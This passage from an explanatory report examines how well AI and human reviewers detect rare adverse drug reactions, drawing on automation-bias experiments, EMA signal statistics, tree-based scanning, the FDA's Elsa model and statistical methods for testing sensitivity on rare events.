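The second row comes from multiplying the miss rates of the human and the model. For the older patients, that is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so together they find 73%. This assumes that their mistakes are unrelated. If unusual symptoms confuse both, the benefit will be smaller. The human also has to read all 10,000 reports instead of 575, which removes most of the saving from using the model.

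*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which double reading (two people reviewing the same case) reduced the low-prevalence effect and another in which it did not.

A cheaper option is to have people search first and see the AI's answer afterwards. In Kunar's second experiment, this reduced missed cancers from 29% to 21%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The gain came from cancers that the software had marked in the wrong place. Searching first made no significant difference for cancers that the software had left unmarked. Viewing the marks also has to be compulsory, because when students could choose, they looked at them for only 34% of images.

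Wording can help too. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, replaced the marks with short text messages. People still relied on the messages too much, but they missed fewer cancers when the software flagged only suspected cancers and never displayed "Cancer Absent". By the same logic, software that ranks safety reports should probably not label low-ranked ones "no reaction".

Warnings can protect people from wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), 72 physicians assessed six invented patients with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice for three of the patients contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others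 (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), though such a light can only appear on cases that somebody opens.

Another approach makes rare targets seem less rare. Becker and colleagues added extra pictures with known targets to a search task and told participants afterwards whether they had been right. The participants then found more of the real targets, but they improved less on the kind of target that appeared less often in the extra pictures. An agency that added known liver injuries to its assessors' workload might therefore make them better at finding liver injuries without helping them notice a harm that nobody expects. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding known cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, which uses a second reader.

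### Drug safety assessors

A limited search of PubMed, the main index of medical papers, found no experiment that compared drug safety assessors working with and without AI. It returned reviews and tests of models without human assessors, such as *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (2026). *AI for Causality Assessment in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) is a plan for a review of the field. The closest study is probably the one by Lu and colleagues, which included human reviewers, but skin reactions were too common among its patients to show much about rare events.

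The evidence on drug safety is therefore indirect, but there are reasons to think some of it transfers. Assessors look for rare things, since only 2% or 3% of vigiRank's candidates became signals, a rate between the two lowest prevalences in Wolfe's experiment. They also get little feedback. A missed breast cancer usually comes to light within a few years, but a wrongly dismissed safety report may never attract attention again.

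The size of the effect could be quite different. Much of the low-prevalence effect in images comes from people who stop looking too soon, and an assessor who reads a one-page report to the end cannot make quite the same mistake. Assessors can also spend hours on a difficult case and discuss it with colleagues, and later reports of the same harm may give them another chance to detect it. They could still demand too much evidence before calling a pair a signal, since most of the pairs they see turn out not to be one.

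## What is known from systems in daily use

There are no experiments on drug safety assessors, so the next best evidence comes from systems that agencies already run. The record for statistical screening covers more than a decade and includes counts of what happened to potential signals, but the record for language models covers about eighteen months and has hardly any measurements.

### Where regulators' signals come from

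The Pharmacovigilance Risk Assessment Committee, the EU's expert safety committee, began work in 2012. Păcurariu (2018), in *The Role of Signal Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, classified the 125 signals the committee discussed between September 2012 and December 2013.

| Source | Signals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous reports | 90 | 72% |
| Randomised trials | 10 | 8% |
| Observational studies | 10 | 8% |
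| Published case reports | 8 | 6.4% |
| Other | 7 | 5.6% |

A spontaneous report can lead to a signal because software detects an excess of similar reports, or because somebody reads it and starts to worry. Păcurariu does not separate the two, so the 72% is not the share that statistical screening found. The first row also includes signals that came from both spontaneous and published reports. A few signals rested on a single case, such as one of pancreatitis with the cancer drug erlotinib. The usual statistical rules can't flag a single report, so a person almost certainly noticed those.

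*Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* (Insani, Pacurariu and colleagues, 2018) examined 172 signals from 2012 to 2016 that had ended in either a change to the product information or no action. Spontaneous reports supported 87% of them, but the files showed disproportionate reporting for only 71 (41%). If the files were complete, statistical screening could have been the first to raise at most about two in five of the signals.

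Disproportionate reporting did not predict the committee's decision either. The product information changed after 40 of the 71 signals that had it (56%) and after 61 of the 101 that did not (60%). Assessors had discarded most weak candidates before the committee saw any, so the statistics can still be useful for picking candidates out of millions of drug-event pairs, even if they don't help in choosing among the few that remain.

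Support from several kinds of evidence was a much better predictor. The product information changed for 18 of the 20 signals supported by at least three kinds of evidence (spontaneous reports, observational studies, clinical studies or laboratory work). After adjustment, the odds of a change were 7.8 times as high as for other signals, though the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 40.1. Signals with a plausible mechanism also led to a change more often (73%, compared with 39% of the rest). The committee may have used these features as its criteria, so they are a better guide to its decisions than to which harms were real.

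Harms confined to a few patients are likely to score poorly on such criteria, because trials and overall averages tend to miss them and spontaneous reports may be the only evidence. Signals supported only by spontaneous reports can still lead to changes in the product information, and they made up 43% of the signals that did.

Regulators do find some harms of this kind. One of the committee's early signals concerned codeine, a painkiller that had been in use for more than 50 years. It can be life-threatening for people who inherit an unusually active form of the enzyme that converts it to morphine. Of the 60 signals that EMA lists for 2025, five name a particular group, leaving aside drug interactions:

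- elderly people who received the chikungunya vaccine
- newborns treated with diazoxide
- patients with one type of lymphoma who received certain cell therapies
- children whose mothers took ponatinib during pregnancy
- children whose fathers took valproate

By the end of the year, one of the five problems had led to a change in the product information, one had led to a formal review of the medicine, and three were still open. The list doesn't show whether software or a person noticed each problem first.

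### How many potential signals lead to action

EMA's published figures cover only the potential signals that its staff opened for detailed review, not the statistical alerts they looked at and passed over. Of the 1,201 potential signals reviewed in 2025, 68% came from screening EudraVigilance, 27% from the scientific literature and 4% from other regulators.

| Outcome by the end of 2025 | Potential signals | Share |
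|---|---|---|
| Closed without further action | 894 | 74.4% |
| Kept under observation | 99 | 8.2% |
| Review still open | 175 | 14.6% |
| Assessed by the expert committee | 33 | 2.7% |

The table mixes sources, so it doesn't show the success rate of statistical screening alone. Even if all 33 successes had come from screening, they would be only 4% of the roughly 817 potential signals that screening supplied.

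Many signals that reach the committee do not lead to action. Of the year's 60 signals, 43% led to a recommended change in the product information. If the same share applied to EMA's 33, about 14 of them led to a recommended change, or one for every 85 potential signals reviewed. The final number may be higher because some assessments were still open.

Results over a longer period are similar. According to the trade publisher Citeline, a study of the committee's first six years counted 26,000 potential signals and 453 recommendations, just over half of them for label changes, or roughly one recommended label change for every 110 potential signals.

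Companies had an even lower yield in a pilot that began in February 2018, when they started monitoring EudraVigilance for selected substances. By December 2025, regulators had received 61 separate notifications of signals from companies. Regulators considered 13 valid and eventually confirmed one. Companies can also report signals in their periodic safety reports, so the 61 don't include everything they found. The EU ended the pilot in 2025.

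Software also affects these counts at an earlier stage, by finding duplicates. EMA staff assessed about 203,000 suspected pairs of duplicate reports in 2025, slightly fewer than in 2024, but the number of merged master reports they created doubled, from about 53,000 to 107,000. EMA attributes the increase partly to a change that made the algorithm more precise and partly to clearing a backlog of Canadian duplicates. For a rare reaction, an undetected duplicate can raise the count from two cases to the three that the usual rule requires, and wrongly merging reports about two different patients can lower it from three to two. The annual report gives no error rate for the algorithm.

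### Scanning a whole tree of diagnoses

Spontaneous reports work best for events that rarely have a cause other than a drug. In a retrospective test on data from 2000 to 2010, Păcurariu and colleagues compared EudraVigilance, the EU database of these reports, with a network of European health records. EudraVigilance identified 71% of the known drug links to blistering skin reactions. The health records were most useful for hip fractures, identifying 60% of the known links. Both did poorly for heart attacks, with 20% for EudraVigilance and 25% for the health records. Health records are therefore worth searching when a drug may increase the rate of a common illness, but the searcher has to decide which illnesses to look for.

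The Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored 23 outcomes that its designers had chosen in advance, so a harm outside the list could not raise a signal. Tree-based scanning, often called TreeScan after its software, covers hundreds or thousands of diagnoses at once. It arranges them in a tree, with related diagnoses close together. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of paralytic ileus, in which the bowel stops moving. That diagnosis is a single leaf, while "Diseases of the Digestive System" is one of the largest branches. The software tests every leaf and every branch, in four steps:

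1. It counts the cases (c) among people who took the drug and calculates the number expected (E) if the drug had no effect.
2. Wherever c is larger than E, it calculates a score. In the simplest version, this is c × ln(c ÷ E) − (c − E).
3. It generates thousands of artificial datasets in which the drug has no effect, and records the highest score anywhere in the tree each time.
4. It reports a signal if a real score is higher than the top score in at least 95% of the artificial datasets.

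The last two steps deal with multiple testing. An observed excess is flagged only if it is more extreme than the largest one that chance would usually produce anywhere in the tree, so the probability of even one false alarm stays at about 5%.

Branches help when doctors record the same harm under different codes. Suppose three neighbouring diagnoses each have 3 cases when 1 is expected. For each diagnosis, chance would produce at least 3 cases about 8% of the time, and the score is only 1.3. The branch that contains all three has 9 cases when 3 are expected. Chance would produce at least 9 only 0.4% of the time, and the branch scores 3.9. In a tree with thousands of branches, even that would probably not be enough for a signal, but it comes much closer than the separate diagnoses. The benefit also depends on how the tree groups diagnoses. The reports of itching after cetirizine were split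 between skin complaints and drug withdrawal, which a typical tree would put on different branches.

The FDA has tried the method in Sentinel, a network of insurance and health records that covered more than 223 million people by September 2017. *Pilot of Self-Controlled Tree-Temporal Scan Analysis for Gardasil Vaccine* (Yih, Maro and colleagues, 2016) used a version that also searches over time, looking for diagnoses that cluster in any part of the 56 days after a dose. Each person serves as their own comparison. The pilot scanned emergency and hospital diagnoses in people aged 9 to 26 who had received a first dose of Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus. The scan found expected reactions such as cellulitis, a skin infection, and produced no false alarms, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *Application of TreeScan Data Mining Method to HPV9 Gardasil 9 Vaccine*.

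The scan raised few false alarms among so many diagnoses, which is a good result, and it found a known reaction, which shows that it can detect at least some harms. This is weak evidence that it can detect unknown rare harms, because nobody knows whether the vaccine caused any. The settings also excluded some kinds of harm. Doctors usually diagnose narcolepsy in a clinic, often months after it begins, so a scan of hospital diagnoses within 56 days would probably have missed the cases that followed Pandemrix.

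Searching over time would have helped with myocarditis, because the Datalink's fixed three-week window diluted a risk concentrated in the first week. The scan would still need separate runs for young men, because the tree divides diagnoses, not patients. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* used expected counts adjusted for age and sex, but this adjustment does not replace separate runs.

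The method is also less reliable when background cases are extremely rare. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, reviewed 44 studies, including 16 on vaccine safety and 10 on drug safety. In one set of simulations, small samples could produce inaccurate alerts and too many false alarms. Analysts might also have to drop very rare outcomes that had no background cases, because the formula divides by the expected count and fails when that count is zero. This version of the method may therefore leave out diseases that almost never occur without the drug, even though these should be the easiest to attribute to it.

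### Elsa

The FDA launched Elsa, a language model for all its staff, on 2 June 2025. The agency described it as a tool for reading, writing and summarising that could "summarize adverse events to support safety profile assessments". Staff could also use it to compare drug labels, and the agency was already using it to speed up reviews of trial protocols. Marty Makary, then commissioner, called the pilot with scientific reviewers very successful, but the announcement included no supporting figures.

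According to RAPS's *FDA* (2025), an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, early staff reactions were mixed. Some found the model's answers accurate, while others pointed out that its training data ended in April 2024. The cutoff is a practical limitation for safety work. For example, the model could not have learned in training about the cetirizine warning that the FDA announced in May 2025, so a reviewer would have had to supply the document.

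In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had cited studies that did not exist. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's chief AI officer, had said the previous month that the system "can't hallucinate" because it had to give citations when working on documents. He then narrowed the claim, saying that Elsa could not invent things when staff used it with a library of documents it had to cite, but that without a library it could hallucinate like any other language model.

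Even the narrower claim is too strong. Requiring a model to cite documents can stop it from making up a source, but the model can still misread the source or leave out the most important part. The accurate but incomplete summary of serious bleeding described earlier could cite the trial report correctly, and a reviewer who checked the citation would find the overall rate where the summary said it was.

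Walsh's other safeguard was human review. Staff receive training and on-screen reminders to check Elsa's answers, and several of them look at a document before the FDA publishes it. These checks should catch many invented references, but they may be less effective at catching omissions. Reviewers in the experiments on automation bias often overlooked what the software had missed, and several people who all read the same summary could miss the same thing.

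About 6,000 employees used Elsa each week in its first month, according to Walsh. Their tasks included reviews, administration and removing personal details from adverse event reports before publication. RAPS does not say how many of them used it to assess harms. Neither the launch announcement nor Walsh's remarks include an error rate, whether overall, for rare events or for particular groups of patients.

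The merged adverse event database that the FDA adopted in March 2026 makes searches easier, but a wider mix of reports can also mask signals. Păcurariu cites a study in which signals appeared in small national databases but not in larger international ones. The FDA's merged database could have the same problem if analysts compare each product with everything in it.

Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, Sridhar Mantha, had also all left. Tala Fakhouri, a specialist in AI and regulation, said it was unclear who now led and governed the agency's AI work. The number of AI uses the FDA reported had risen by 148% between 2024 and 2025, and in December 2025 the agency announced plans to use AI agents, which can carry out tasks in several steps, in reviews and inspections. It appointed a deputy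 commissioner for technology and AI in September 2026, according to RAPS's *FDA names permanent CDER, CBER directors, new deputy commissioner for AI*.

To comply with an executive order, the FDA has used the name "Super Intelligence", or SI, on its web pages since November 2026 for what it formerly called AI (FDA, 2026). The new name does not indicate a more capable system.

Judging by what it has published, EMA has moved more cautiously. Its 2025 pilots covered automatic literature review, automatic assessment of individual cases and a reference set of known reactions. EMA and national agencies have discussed an "innovate, validate, implement" sequence, which would put testing before routine use. The annual report gives no results from the pilots, so we can't yet compare the two agencies' tools.

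### What the guidance asks for

The most detailed guidance is the CIOMS report on AI in pharmacovigilance, which has no legal force. According to CIOMS's *Working groups* page, the report's expert group first met in May 2022, and CIOMS published the report on 4 December 2025.

CIOMS recommends validating models according to risk, with more checks where a mistake could do more harm. It covers testing before deployment and after later changes to a model, and lists what developers should disclose about performance. It also treats the combined performance of a person and a model as something to assess separately. That is sensible, since a model's score alone doesn't show whether its users will catch its mistakes.

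The report also has a chapter on fairness and equity, but it advises reporting performance separately for each patient group only "when possible", so the groups with the least data can be left out.

Human oversight can take three forms. A person "in the loop" takes part in each decision, a person "on the loop" monitors the system and can step in, and a person "in command" decides whether and how to use it. When a model filters reports, somebody who reads every report it sets aside can find its misses, but somebody who only monitors daily totals would be unlikely to notice that it had misfiled three unusual reports about newborns.

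The regulators' documents are less specific about pharmacovigilance. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA proposed that companies define exactly what a model is for, then judge its risk by how much it influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the more evidence of reliability the company should provide. The draft addresses companies that submit evidence to the FDA, not the agency's own use of Elsa. EMA's 2024 reflection paper on AI makes companies responsible for validating and monitoring the models they use in pharmacovigilance and documenting their performance. In January 2026, the two agencies jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development, including human-centred design and performance assessment in proportion to risk.

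None of these documents sets a minimum sensitivity for rare events or for particular patient groups. A single threshold would be hard to justify across tasks as different as translation and causality assessment. But without a minimum, a company can validate a model on common reactions in middle-aged adults and call the result adequate for its purpose. More rules may follow, since the FDA calls a regulatory framework for the technology a key priority and the EMA planned to revise its signal management guidance in 2026.

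### Harms outside the record

Records of daily use show how many potential signals led to action, which is a kind of precision, but not how many real harms were never flagged as potential signals. The sensitivity of statistical screening is therefore still unknown after more than a decade of use, and so is Elsa's.

There are signs that many harms go unrecognised for a long time. The drugs behind the committee's early signals had been on the market for a median of 12.3 years. Among those with patient numbers available, the median was 2.1 million patients per drug by the time of the signal. Delay in detection explains only part of this, because doctors start using old drugs in new ways and some signals only brought one country's label into line with another's. Still, there are probably harms that nobody recognises today but that will be on drug labels in ten years.

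Changes in the counts are equally hard to interpret. EMA reviewed 1,888 potential signals in 2020 and 1,201 in 2025. If its staff had just stopped opening the weakest cases, a larger share should have reached the committee, but EMA reports that the share has stayed at about 3%. There may have been fewer new harms to find, or the screening may have missed more of them, and the counts can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

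Following up closed cases could identify some missed harms. If regulators later added one of the 894 reactions they dismissed in 2025 to a label, that would count as a miss, although there may have been too little evidence at the time. The annual report does not include this follow-up. Such a check would still find only harms that somebody eventually recognised.

The same problem makes it hard to learn from experience with language models. If a summary left out a harm to a small group and the reviewer who relied on it found nothing wrong, the agency's records would show a review that took less time than usual and raised no concerns, just as they would if the drug were safe.

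## How to test a reviewer on events that almost never occur

Unlike records of daily use, a test can measure sensitivity, provided the testers know the right answers and have enough true cases. Both conditions are hard to meet when the events are rare.

*Critical appraisal of artificial intelligence for rare-event recognition*, by Norén and colleagues, gives a framework for testing systems that look for rare events, whether they use simple rules, trained classifiers or language models. It draws on three systems developed for safety reports: rules that retrieve reports about pregnancy, a model that detects duplicates and a small language model that blacks out people's names. All three search for something rare, though none looks for new harms. Norén and co-author Meldau helped build some of these systems, so the examples are not an outside audit.

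### Deciding what counts as a true case

The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Pregnancy algorithm* describes a program for finding reports about medicines that the mother took before or during pregnancy. The program first rules out reports that are unlikely to concern a pregnancy, then flags any remaining report that meets at least one of its criteria. By design, it excludes reports about medicines taken by the father, breastfeeding, or patients over 50.

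These limits are reasonable, but they determine which failures a test can detect. One of EMA's 2025 signals concerned children whose fathers took valproate. An analyst who relied on this program to find every report of harm before birth would miss such reports, and the program's sensitivity score would not fall, because the testers do not count them as true cases.

The definition also depends on what happens after a flag. CIOMS notes that an organisation may flag more possible duplicates if a person checks each suspected pair, but should be more careful if software removes them automatically before the statistical screening.

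Sometimes the record doesn't contain the answer. Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, tested their model on duplicates that national agencies had confirmed. The agencies often hold details that VigiBase lacks, so even a careful person using only VigiBase could not have recognised all the duplicates. A low score on such a set therefore reflects both the model's mistakes and missing information. Giving the same records to human readers would help separate the two.

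### Keeping the realistic mix

The pregnancy program's evaluators used two test sets. To measure precision, they ran the program on 30,000 randomly chosen reports and read the 344 it flagged, of which 316 (92%) were about pregnancies. They could therefore measure precision at the real prevalence without reading the other 29,656 reports.

To measure sensitivity, the evaluators excluded patients aged 45 or over and males aged 18 or over, then read all 7,874 reports in the sample. They found 253 pregnancy reports, of which the program had flagged 75%. Together, the two results imply that about 1.4% of all reports concern a pregnancy, so without the age and sex limits the evaluators would have had to read roughly 18,000 reports to find as many. Because of the age limit, the 75% figure does not cover pregnancies at 45 or later.

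The other two evaluations also measured precision on random samples.

| System | Sample for precision | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy rules | 30,000 reports | 92% | 75% |
| Duplicates, drugs | 100 flagged pairs from 20.5 billion | 54% | 40% to 86%, depending on the reference set |
| Duplicates, vaccines | 100 flagged pairs from 3.2 billion | 92% | 80% to 85% |
| Name redaction | 5,042 narratives | 55% | 87% |

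To test models that detect duplicate reports, Barrett and colleagues fed each model random pairs of reports until it had flagged 100 pairs, which a doctor then judged. True duplicates are extremely rare, but computers can easily compare billions of pairs, so the human work stayed small.

A realistic overall mix can still hide a failure in one country. The previous duplicate detector treated a match on a rare drug or event as strong evidence that two reports described the same patient, and it judged rarity by worldwide figures. If a drug is rare worldwide but common in one country, unrelated reports from that country can look like duplicates. The detector's precision was 41% worldwide, but the doctor checked 15 of its flagged pairs from one African country and found no duplicates. Removing all the suspected duplicates there would have cut the country's reports from 19,042 to 13,363, a loss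 of 30%.

The new model uses national figures and would have removed only 286 of those reports. Six of the 15 pairs checked were duplicates. That is a very small sample, but the contrast is large enough to matter. The older detector might have removed nearly a third of the reports of a harm confined to patients in that country before anyone counted them.

### Including the difficult cases

Test sets often contain too many easy cases because of how people found the cases. One of the sets the FDA supplied for the duplicate study consists of pairs that the FDA's own software detected and a reviewer confirmed. It can't include duplicates the software missed, so a model that works similarly will tend to score well on it. For another set, at least two reviewers annotated the pairs by hand.

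The sets from Britain, Spain and the Netherlands had a different bias. Many of their duplicates had an identifier linking one report to the other, which made them easy to match. Such links are uncommon in practice, and only one of the 100 flagged drug pairs had one. Barrett and colleagues therefore recalculated sensitivity with the links disabled, and the new model still found more duplicates than the old one in every set.

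In *Automated redaction of names in adverse event reports using transformer-based neural networks*, Meldau, Bista and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by testing on a random sample of 5,042 narratives, only 71 of which contained a name. For training, they had used software to pick out narratives likely to contain names, but it worked less well for initials. Choosing the test narratives the same way would probably have left too few initials in the test, and initials were the hardest names for the model to find. The model found 94% of name parts longer than three characters but only 75% of shorter ones.

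In the random sample, a version trained only on hospital records found 66% of the name parts in the safety reports. Adding safety reports to the training data raised this to 87%, and all of the gain came from short names. A vendor who tested the first version only on long names would have seen no reason to retrain it.

CIOMS also warns that the training and test sets may cover the same few drugs and reactions, while the system will have to handle many more. Some test cases should involve drugs and reactions absent from the reviewer's training, to check whether it can notice unfamiliar harms.

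### Putting a price on each mistake

An F1 score treats a miss and a false alarm as equally costly, which is rarely true in safety work. Suppose a miss does as much damage as C false alarms. If a report has a probability p of being a true case, flagging it is worthwhile when:

p × C > 1 − p

If missing a real harm is 200 times as bad as raising a false alarm, the reviewer should flag every report with more than about a 0.5% probability of describing a real harm. Most of its flags will be false, but it will still be doing what its users need.

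In the name redaction study, adding hand-written rules to the language model lowered the F1 score from 67% to 40%, because the rules raised about 320 extra false alarms. The rules also caught two or three name parts that the model had missed, including a surname. The combination is therefore better if one leaked name is worse than about 100 to 160 unnecessary deletions, which can't be determined from the F1 scores.

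In duplicate detection, a false alarm is a more serious mistake than a miss. In Drug Safety Matters' *How to use artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance, part 1*, a podcast interview, Norén explains that a missed duplicate may waste an assessor's time, whereas wrongly removing an important report as a duplicate could delay a signal or prevent its detection.

In emergency medicine, by contrast, catching every case matters more than avoiding false alarms. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a test of software that alerts radiologists to aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery. Only 21.1% of its alerts were correct. That many false alarms may be acceptable because the condition can kill within hours, but the software still missed about one case in seven.

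False alarms can also cause misses by tiring reviewers. According to Norén, simple rules for detecting duplicates have flagged almost every true pair, but among so many false ones that the human reviewers failed to recognise the real duplicates. A test has to score the combined process as well as the software, since only the software had high sensitivity in this case.

### Reading the mistakes one by one

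Two misses count equally in a sensitivity score even if one is trivial and the other could be fatal. Norén and colleagues therefore propose examining individual cases in a structured way alongside the statistics.

In the redaction study, at least one part of a name slipped through in 13 of the 71 narratives that contained names. A specialist who did not know the details of the model's design assessed these 13 using a guide written in advance. The specialist judged that one could identify the patient directly, two could do so in combination with other details, and the remaining ten were unlikely to identify anyone.

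The specialist also examined the false alarms, reading each narrative first with the text blacked out and then with it restored. About 20% of the narratives with a false alarm had lost clinically relevant information, which is about 1 in 160 of all narratives. This check matters for safety work because a tool that redacts too much could remove the detail that would have explained a reaction.

Reading the errors can also show how to fix them. Most of the pregnancy program's misses happened because some pregnancy terms had not been translated into MedDRA. The next most common reason was that only the free text mentioned the pregnancy. The program's sensitivity was 91% for reports in the standard international electronic format, so it must have been below 75% for the rest. For those remaining reports, a better term list might improve sensitivity more than a better algorithm would.

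### How many true cases a test needs

If a reviewer finds all n true cases in a test, the lowest sensitivity s that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies:

sⁿ = 0.05

This is the calculation behind the rule of three, applied to misses instead of adverse events. The table assumes that 0.1% of reports are true cases and that the testers draw reports at random from the whole database.

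| True cases, all found | Sensitivity could be as low as | Random reports needed | Reports needed if the cases must come from a subgroup making up 2% of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 5,000 | 250,000 |
| 20 | 86% | 20,000 | 1 million |
| 59 | 95% | 59,000 | About 3 million |
| 299 | 99% | 299,000 | About 15 million |

A reviewer could score perfectly on a test with 20 true cases, five of them in patients over 75, and still miss nearly half of all such cases in that age group.

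To show a sensitivity of at least 95%, a reviewer must find all of 59 true cases. At five minutes per report, reading 59,000 reports to find those cases would take nearly 5,000 hours. Even a reviewer that finds 99% of true cases in the long run has only a 55% chance of finding all 59. If the testers allow one miss, they need 93 true cases to show the same sensitivity.

Testers need the 3 million reports only if they cannot pick out the subgroup beforehand. If every report gave the patient's age, they could draw 59,000 reports from older patients alone. That is still a lot of reading, and testers cannot select reports this way for a group defined by a gene that nobody tested.

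### Adding true cases and correcting the weights

The usual shortcut is an enriched test set, which contains more true cases than a random sample would. Testers can read every report that seems likely to contain a true case and only a small share of the others, then weight the reports to restore the original proportions.

In the earlier example, the reviewer finds 80 of the 100 true cases in 100,000 reports. Suppose a keyword search picks out 2,000 reports that contain 90 of the true cases. The reviewer finds 78 of those 90 but only 2 of the 10 that the search missed. The testers read all 2,000 reports and one in fifty of the remaining 98,000, so each true case they find in that smaller sample counts as fifty.

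| True cases in the sample of the remainder | Chance | Estimated sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 87% |
| One, which the reviewer missed | 13% | 56% |
| One, which the reviewer found | 3% | 91% |

The actual sensitivity is 80%. Most tests of this kind would overstate it, and a few would be badly wrong because a single report has so much influence on the estimate. The weights are correct, but the tests include too few difficult cases for weighting to make the estimate reliable.

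Precision is easier to correct for prevalence if the test includes enough ordinary reports. A balanced test with 100 ordinary reports is much too small, because one false alarm among them is compatible with a false alarm rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a reviewer with 80% sensitivity could then have a precision between 1% and 76%.

The pregnancy evaluation suggests a better way to enrich. Its testers removed patients who were unlikely to be pregnant instead of selecting reports that mentioned pregnancy, which kept vaguely worded reports in the sample. This method suits few other harms, because testers seldom know of a patient characteristic that almost rules the harm out.

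### Planting cases

Testers can also add known cases to the reviewer's ordinary work, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms. Adding 59 such cases to 100,000 reports would raise the prevalence only from 0.10% to 0.16%, so the task would change little for the software or the people using it. If all 59 cases were patients over 75, the testers could measure sensitivity in that group without reading millions of reports.

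Testers can also plant synthetic cases, such as pairs of reports that differ only in the patient's age. These pairs would show whether the stated age affects the reviewer's answer, but not much about how the reviewer handles real reports on older patients, whose illness may look different. An 80-year-old with liver injury may be confused and tired rather than jaundiced, take nine other medicines and have a report that contains little more than the word "unwell". A synthetic case based on a younger patient's report would lack these difficulties, and one written by a language model may resemble a textbook description that another language model recognises easily. Sensitivity measured on planted cases therefore probably overstates sensitivity to real ones. Planted cases also test only for the kinds of harm that somebody thought to include, and the agency has to remove them all before it counts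 cases or issues warnings.

### Replaying past discoveries

A replay tests the reviewer on historical signals, using only the reports that existed at the time. CIOMS prefers historical signals to known reactions for this kind of testing. The EU reference set includes dates, which make it easier to choose the cut-off date for each replay. Replayed cases also include the vague early reports that planted cases tend to lack.

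The testers need a copy of the database as it stood on the cut-off date. Deleting reports received later from today's database is not enough, because earlier reports may contain follow-up details or more accurate codes added after that date.

To test a language model on a harm it doesn't already know about, testers need one that nobody had suspected in print before the model's training data ended. Elsa's training data ended before the FDA's warning about itching linked to cetirizine, for example, but researchers had described the itch years earlier. Testers could replace the drug's name with a code, but a model might still guess the drug from its dose and the condition it treats.

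Recent harms to particular groups are also scarce. EMA named such a group in five of its 2025 signals. At that rate, collecting 59 such signals would take about 12 years, and by then most would be too old to test a new model fairly. A replay also leaves out undiscovered harms.

### Comparing two reviewers

Two reviewers who work separately can provide an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish live in a lake. If one reviewer finds a true cases, another finds b, and m cases are on both lists, the estimated total is:

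total = a × b ÷ m

The formula assumes that a case missed by one reviewer is no harder than average for the other. The table shows what happens when this is false. Each column describes 100 true cases, but in the right-hand column, 20 of them are hard for both reviewers.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Shared difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the AI | 80 | 80 |
| Found by the human | 70 | 70 |
| Found by both | 56 | 65 |
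| Estimated total | 100 | 86 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 6 | 1 |
| Actual number missed by both | 6 | 15 |

If the AI and the human reviewer find the same cases difficult, the AI's estimated sensitivity would be 93% instead of 80%. Harms with unusual symptoms are likely to cause this error. Two language models trained on similar text may miss even more of the same cases than a model and a person do, so high agreement between them is poor evidence that they have found every case.

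Comparing two detectors with each other avoids the assumption. Barrett and colleagues ran the old and new duplicate detectors on the same stream of random pairs. The new one found 2.63 true duplicates per billion pairs and the old one 1.85, which implies that the new one was about 1.4 times as sensitive. These rates are based on only 54 and 41 true duplicates, so the advantage could partly be luck, though tests on outside reference sets also favored the new detector. The ratio doesn't show how many duplicates both detectors missed.

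### Sampling what the AI rejected

The most direct way to look for misses is to read some of the reports the AI reviewer rejected. In the example with 100,000 reports, the reviewer flags 80 true cases and 999 others, and rejects 98,921. Suppose somebody reads 3,000 of the rejected reports, chosen at random, and finds no true case.

If a sample of 3,000 rejected reports contains no true cases, then by the rule of three, up to 1 in 1,000 of all the rejected reports could still be true cases. That would mean about 99 misses and 80 hits, so the sensitivity could be as low as 80 ÷ 179, or 45%. The reviewer actually missed 20 cases, and a sample of that size would contain none of them 54% of the time.

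To reduce the limit to 20 misses, the testers would need to read about 15,000 rejected reports and find no true cases. If there were 20 misses, they would expect to find three in a sample that size.

The testers can do better by sampling where misses are likely. Suppose 5,000 of the rejected reports concern patients over 75 and contain 9 of the 20 misses. A sample of 3,000 from that group would contain five or six of the nine, while a sample of the same size from the whole pile would usually contain none of them. The testers could also concentrate on reports that scored just below the threshold, or on those that a different tool had flagged. These choices depend on a guess about where the AI fails, so the testers should also sample some of the remaining reports at random.

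The people who read the sample are also searching for something extremely rare. If they overlook 30% of the true cases, as Wolfe's volunteers did with the rarest targets, the limit rises from 99 misses to about 141, and the sensitivity could be as low as 36%. Mixing planted cases into the sample would show how many the readers overlook.

Unlike the other methods, sampling can continue for as long as the system is in use. If an agency reads 3,000 rejected reports a month for a year without finding a true case, it will have read 36,000, and the upper limit on the miss rate will have fallen to about 1 in 12,000. Adding the months together is valid only if the AI and the kinds of reports have stayed much the same, so a new version of the model restarts the count.

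### What an evaluation should report

Norén and colleagues provide a comprehensive checklist for organisations that buy or build such models. The failures above suggest a shorter minimum for published results:

- **The task:** what counts as a true case, what the definition excludes, who decided the answers and how often they agreed. In the duplicate study, the two annotators scored 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.
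- **The test cases:** how the testers found them, how common true cases were in the test and in real use, and whether the model could have met the cases or their outcomes in training.
- **The counts:** hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. "Five out of five" warns readers in a way that "100%" does not.
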